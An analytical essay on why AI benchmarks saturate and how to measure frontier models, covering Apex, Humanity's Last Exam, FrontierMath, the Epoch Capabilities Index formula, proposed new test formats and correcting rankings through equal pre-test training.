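MathArena's researchers wanted a test that left models more room to improve, so they collected very hard problems from major 2025 high-school contests and tried them on the frontier models of August 2025. The 12 problems that no model solved became a test called Apex. Another 48, which at least one model had failed, became the Apex Shortlist. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by spring 2026 the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

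Apex started at 0% because the researchers chose problems that the models had failed to solve, which made it look harder than it was. A model that can sometimes solve a problem may fail it during selection through bad luck. Suppose there are 30 candidates: ten that the models can never solve, and 20 that they solve on a fifth of their attempts. After four attempts, each of the 20 still has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being unsolved, so about eight of them are selected along with the ten impossible ones. If the same models then try these 18 problems again, they will average about 9% without having improved.

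Luck of this kind cannot explain a score of 80%. A problem that the models solve half the time has only a 6% chance of going unsolved in four attempts, so few such problems would remain. Most of the rise must come from better models or from memorisation, which is possible because the contest problems had been public for months when GPT-5.5 came out.

A score of zero also doesn't show how far the problems are beyond a model's ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 38 benchmarks from models' scores, and they think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. Few models do well on a new test, and models score nearly the same on a test that is slightly too hard for the best of them as on one that is far too hard.

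Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly. The test would then contain all 50 faulty questions and 95 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys would rise from 5% to 34%. Apex is less at risk than most tests because its problems come from official contests with well-checked answers.

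Apex's bigger weakness is its small size. With 12 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of 11.5 points. A model at 60% would trail the leader by only 1.1 standard errors of the difference between their scores.

Test makers could repeat the selection each time models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers alternate between training models and collecting questions that those models fail. The proof is only loosely relevant to Apex, which MathArena uses to test models, not to train them.

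### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. They invited specialists from many fields to submit questions and offered prizes for the best. A question went to human review only if the leading models of the time could not answer it, so the exam has the selection problems described above. Most of the questions are public, but the organisers kept a private set to check for overfitting. Even after Zhai and colleagues corrected the exam in 2026, the best model they tested scored 48.2%.

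Almost all the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, are secret. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, each with an answer that a program can check. The problems range in difficulty from hard contest questions to research problems, and Epoch AI later added the hardest group, Tier 4.

Keeping the problems private did not stop Tier 4 from saturating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected version, or 42 of the 43 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that later in September 2026 the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. This fits the 60-benchmark study, which found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public tests.

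Keeping test questions secret gives only partial protection against memorisation. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out on its podcast that a developer might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble a hidden test, which would prepare the model well even though it had never seen the questions.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the answers were public. FrontierMath's faulty problems, which outsiders could not check, remained in use until Epoch AI reviewed them itself.

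Some developers may also have access to a private test that others cannot see. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Many people, including some of the contributing mathematicians, learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld some of them as a check.

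Even a developer that keeps its promise can benefit from this kind of access. It can study the problems its models fail, or use scores to choose between versions of a model, while its competitors cannot. This advantage can no longer matter much for Tier 4, because Epoch AI withheld some of those problems from OpenAI too, and a model that missed only one problem in total must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

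I would still prefer a private test whose owner gives every developer the same access, lets independent experts check the answers under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes results for each question. Outsiders could not rerun the test, but they could calculate margins of error from these results.

Unsolved research problems can be published as a benchmark without leaking answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. The benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors, but a mathematician could still make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean.

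The protection against memorisation lasts only until someone publishes a solution, which later models can then learn. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some of the problems may be far beyond any current method. If all models get stuck on the same problems, scores will stop rising.

### Combining tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index

To put models on its common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the logistic model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b as

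$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

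| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and another only ARC-AGI, and both scored 60%. Solving the equation for C gives

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

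The logarithm is 0.405, so the WeirdML model has an ECI of 145.4 + 0.405/0.08 = 150.5, and the ARC-AGI model has an ECI of 145.4 + 0.405/0.21 = 147.3. If both had scored 40%, their ECIs would be 140.3 and 143.5, and the ARC-AGI model would have the higher ECI.

Epoch AI also has to estimate the difficulties and slopes, which it can do only because some models have taken several tests. In its data, for example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scored 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 0.2, these scores would make FrontierMath 13.6 points harder than the mock AIME. Epoch AI can then use that gap to compare a model that took only the mock AIME with one that took only FrontierMath.

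A program estimates all the values together from all the scores. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

Combining tests reduces noise because chance errors on different tests partly cancel out, but the remaining uncertainty can still be larger than the gap between leading models. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval is entirely above o1's, which ends at 143.7, but it overlaps with the interval for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3).

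The index does not correct for memorisation. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index will overestimate models whose developers have optimised them for its component tests. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively, in which case the gap between open and proprietary models is larger than it appears on the index.

### When every component is saturated

The ECI avoids saturation only while some of its component benchmarks remain unsaturated. A LessWrong post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scores 50% on the private Tier 4 problems has an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one that scores 95% has an estimated ECI of 176 ± 4.

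The uncertainty grows because the logistic curve is 5.3 times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same error in the score produces an ECI error 5.3 times as large. The post assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, but warns that this is unrealistic near the extremes. Epoch AI's own model has less noise there, and its formula would make the uncertainty only 2.3 times as large, or about 1.7 points.

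Suppose a new model scores between 97% and 99% on every component. On a test with a slope of 0.2, a score of 97% puts a model 17.4 ECI points above the test's difficulty, and 99% puts it 23.0 points above. A difference of two percentage points, or four questions on GPQA Diamond, would therefore move the estimate by 5.6 ECI points.

Wrong answer keys make this worse because the equation assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. If 3.5% of the keys are wrong and a model matches none of them, it can't appear more than 16.6 points above the test's difficulty, however good it is.

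Epoch AI avoids such estimates by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If every component test were saturated, the best new models would have no ECI. The index can therefore remain useful after any one test is saturated, but only if someone keeps making harder tests.

### Why combined rankings disagree

A combined score also depends on which tests go into it. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In the same month, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* placed Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

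The models' strengths differ, so both rankings can be right. In Lee's separate figures, Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record, but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. For a purchaser who needs a programming assistant, the software engineering scores are a better guide than the overall ranking.

The values also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive. By late October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Such changes are as large as the gaps between the leading models.

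A high ECI also does not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

### Proposals for new kinds of test

In his May 2026 essay, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI declared the classic design obsolete and proposed giving up at least one of its four features. The tasks could involve images, take much longer, produce work that is hard to grade, or go beyond what human experts can do.

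In Burnham's example of a task with images, Epoch AI's staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models got about 40% right. For tasks beyond human experts, Burnham suggested open mathematical problems and optimisation, where a better solution is always welcome. PostTrainBench, for instance, measures how well AI systems can train other models, and its best score was 51.1%.

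Burnham considered all four directions far from saturated, but models soon did well on two of the kinds of test the essay suggested. It listed ARC-AGI and other video-game tests as examples that go beyond text, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI. It also recommended strategy games, especially card-based ones, for testing models on long tasks. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with one such game, Slay the Spire, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A new format alone does not delay saturation for long if the next models can do the tasks.

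Benchmarks built on hard-to-grade work may take longer to saturate, partly because developers can't as easily train models on such work with automatic rewards, but they are also expensive. In the Remote Labor Index, which Burnham praises on Epoch AI's podcast, people compare a model's output with work that a real client accepted from a freelancer. Models were still failing badly on it, and in one case submitted a shapeless blob instead of a Superman logo.

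Language models could do the grading more cheaply, but they tend to favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this with a small number of human judgements. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* shows that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human judgements needed, so a test that needs 1,000 human grades would still need about 500.

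New tests of any kind now cost so much that some people doubt they are worth making. The podcast's host put the cost at millions of dollars for tests that last a year or two. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the strongest models.

Burnham proposes beginning with a few sample tasks and abandoning the project if models solve them. Burnham still sees value in a test that models saturate on the day of its release, since it shows that they can do something people had thought was hard. Such a test is useful as a record of progress, but a company choosing between two leading models would learn nothing from it.

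### Maintaining tests and correcting for practice

*Beyond Benchmarks*, by MathArena's researchers, proposes changing how people run tests more than what the tests contain. It calls for "evaluation platforms" that regularly run new models, replace tests that have saturated or leaked, and publish the models' answers for others to inspect. It says independent organisations with no stake in the results should run these platforms and check that poor settings have not lowered a model's score.

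This partly deals with all three faults, because the operators can replace leaked or saturated tests and pool the results of many small ones. But the replacements make long-term comparisons harder. The best average across MathArena's tests rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later, and those averages rely on estimates for tests that some models never took. Publishing problems and answers also helps later models memorise them, so the arrangement works only as long as someone pays for new problems.

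Hardt is more optimistic about the old format. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He bases his argument on rankings rather than scores. Models' scores on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the 2010s, did not carry over to other datasets, but their ranking usually did. When researchers trained the main models of that period on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, they ranked in the same order.

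Those models had all trained on the same data, whereas language models have had different amounts of training on the kind of task a test uses. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU and GSM8K. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that rankings on different benchmarks agree much better after such training.

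The method needs suitable training data for each test. A newer version, described in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), avoids this need by using reinforcement learning at test time. It brought the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together about as well as the original method did.

Equal practice corrects for familiarity with a type of task. However, it measures what a model could learn to do rather than how it performs when a customer first uses it. It also requires access to the model's training, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest commercial models. Nor can it separate models that score near the maximum. If two models solve 97% of AIME problems, further practice will not show which is better.

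Hardt is also wary of combining tests, because a combined ranking becomes more sensitive to changes that should not matter as its tests become more varied. In some popular rankings, adding a few weak models can alter the order of the strongest ones. I think this is a good reason to publish the component scores with any index, but indices are still worth keeping because no single test can cover several years of progress.

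### Why saturated tests are worth keeping

A test that cannot separate the strongest models may still separate weaker ones, which is why *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends AIME and HMMT for small models. The small model that Oladri and colleagues tested solved 11 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, so better and worse models could still get clearly different scores.

Comparing models on AIME requires problems they have not seen. Researchers drew wrong conclusions about random rewards from tests on older problems that the models had seen. The 2026 AIME is a safer choice for a small model trained before February 2026, but its 30 problems are too few to compare two similar models without adding other contests.

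Saturated tests also help place older models on a common scale. GPT-2, from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, as Ho and colleagues note, and so would many better models of its time. Only easier tests can show the differences between them, which is one reason the ECI still includes such tests.

Developers can also use a saturated test as a regression check, to make sure that a model has not been damaged by compressing it to cut running costs, training it further on another skill or changing the software that runs it. This works because a score of 95% can still fall a long way. Suppose the changed model fails six GPQA Diamond questions that the old one solved, and solves none that the old one failed. If the change had no real effect, the paired test described earlier gives a probability of 0.03 for a split at least this uneven.

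Memorisation is less of a problem when a developer checks a new version of a model for regressions, because both versions saw the same questions. But it can still hide damage, since a model may recall the answer to a familiar problem after losing some of its ability to work out new ones. A regression check should therefore include a few fresh questions.
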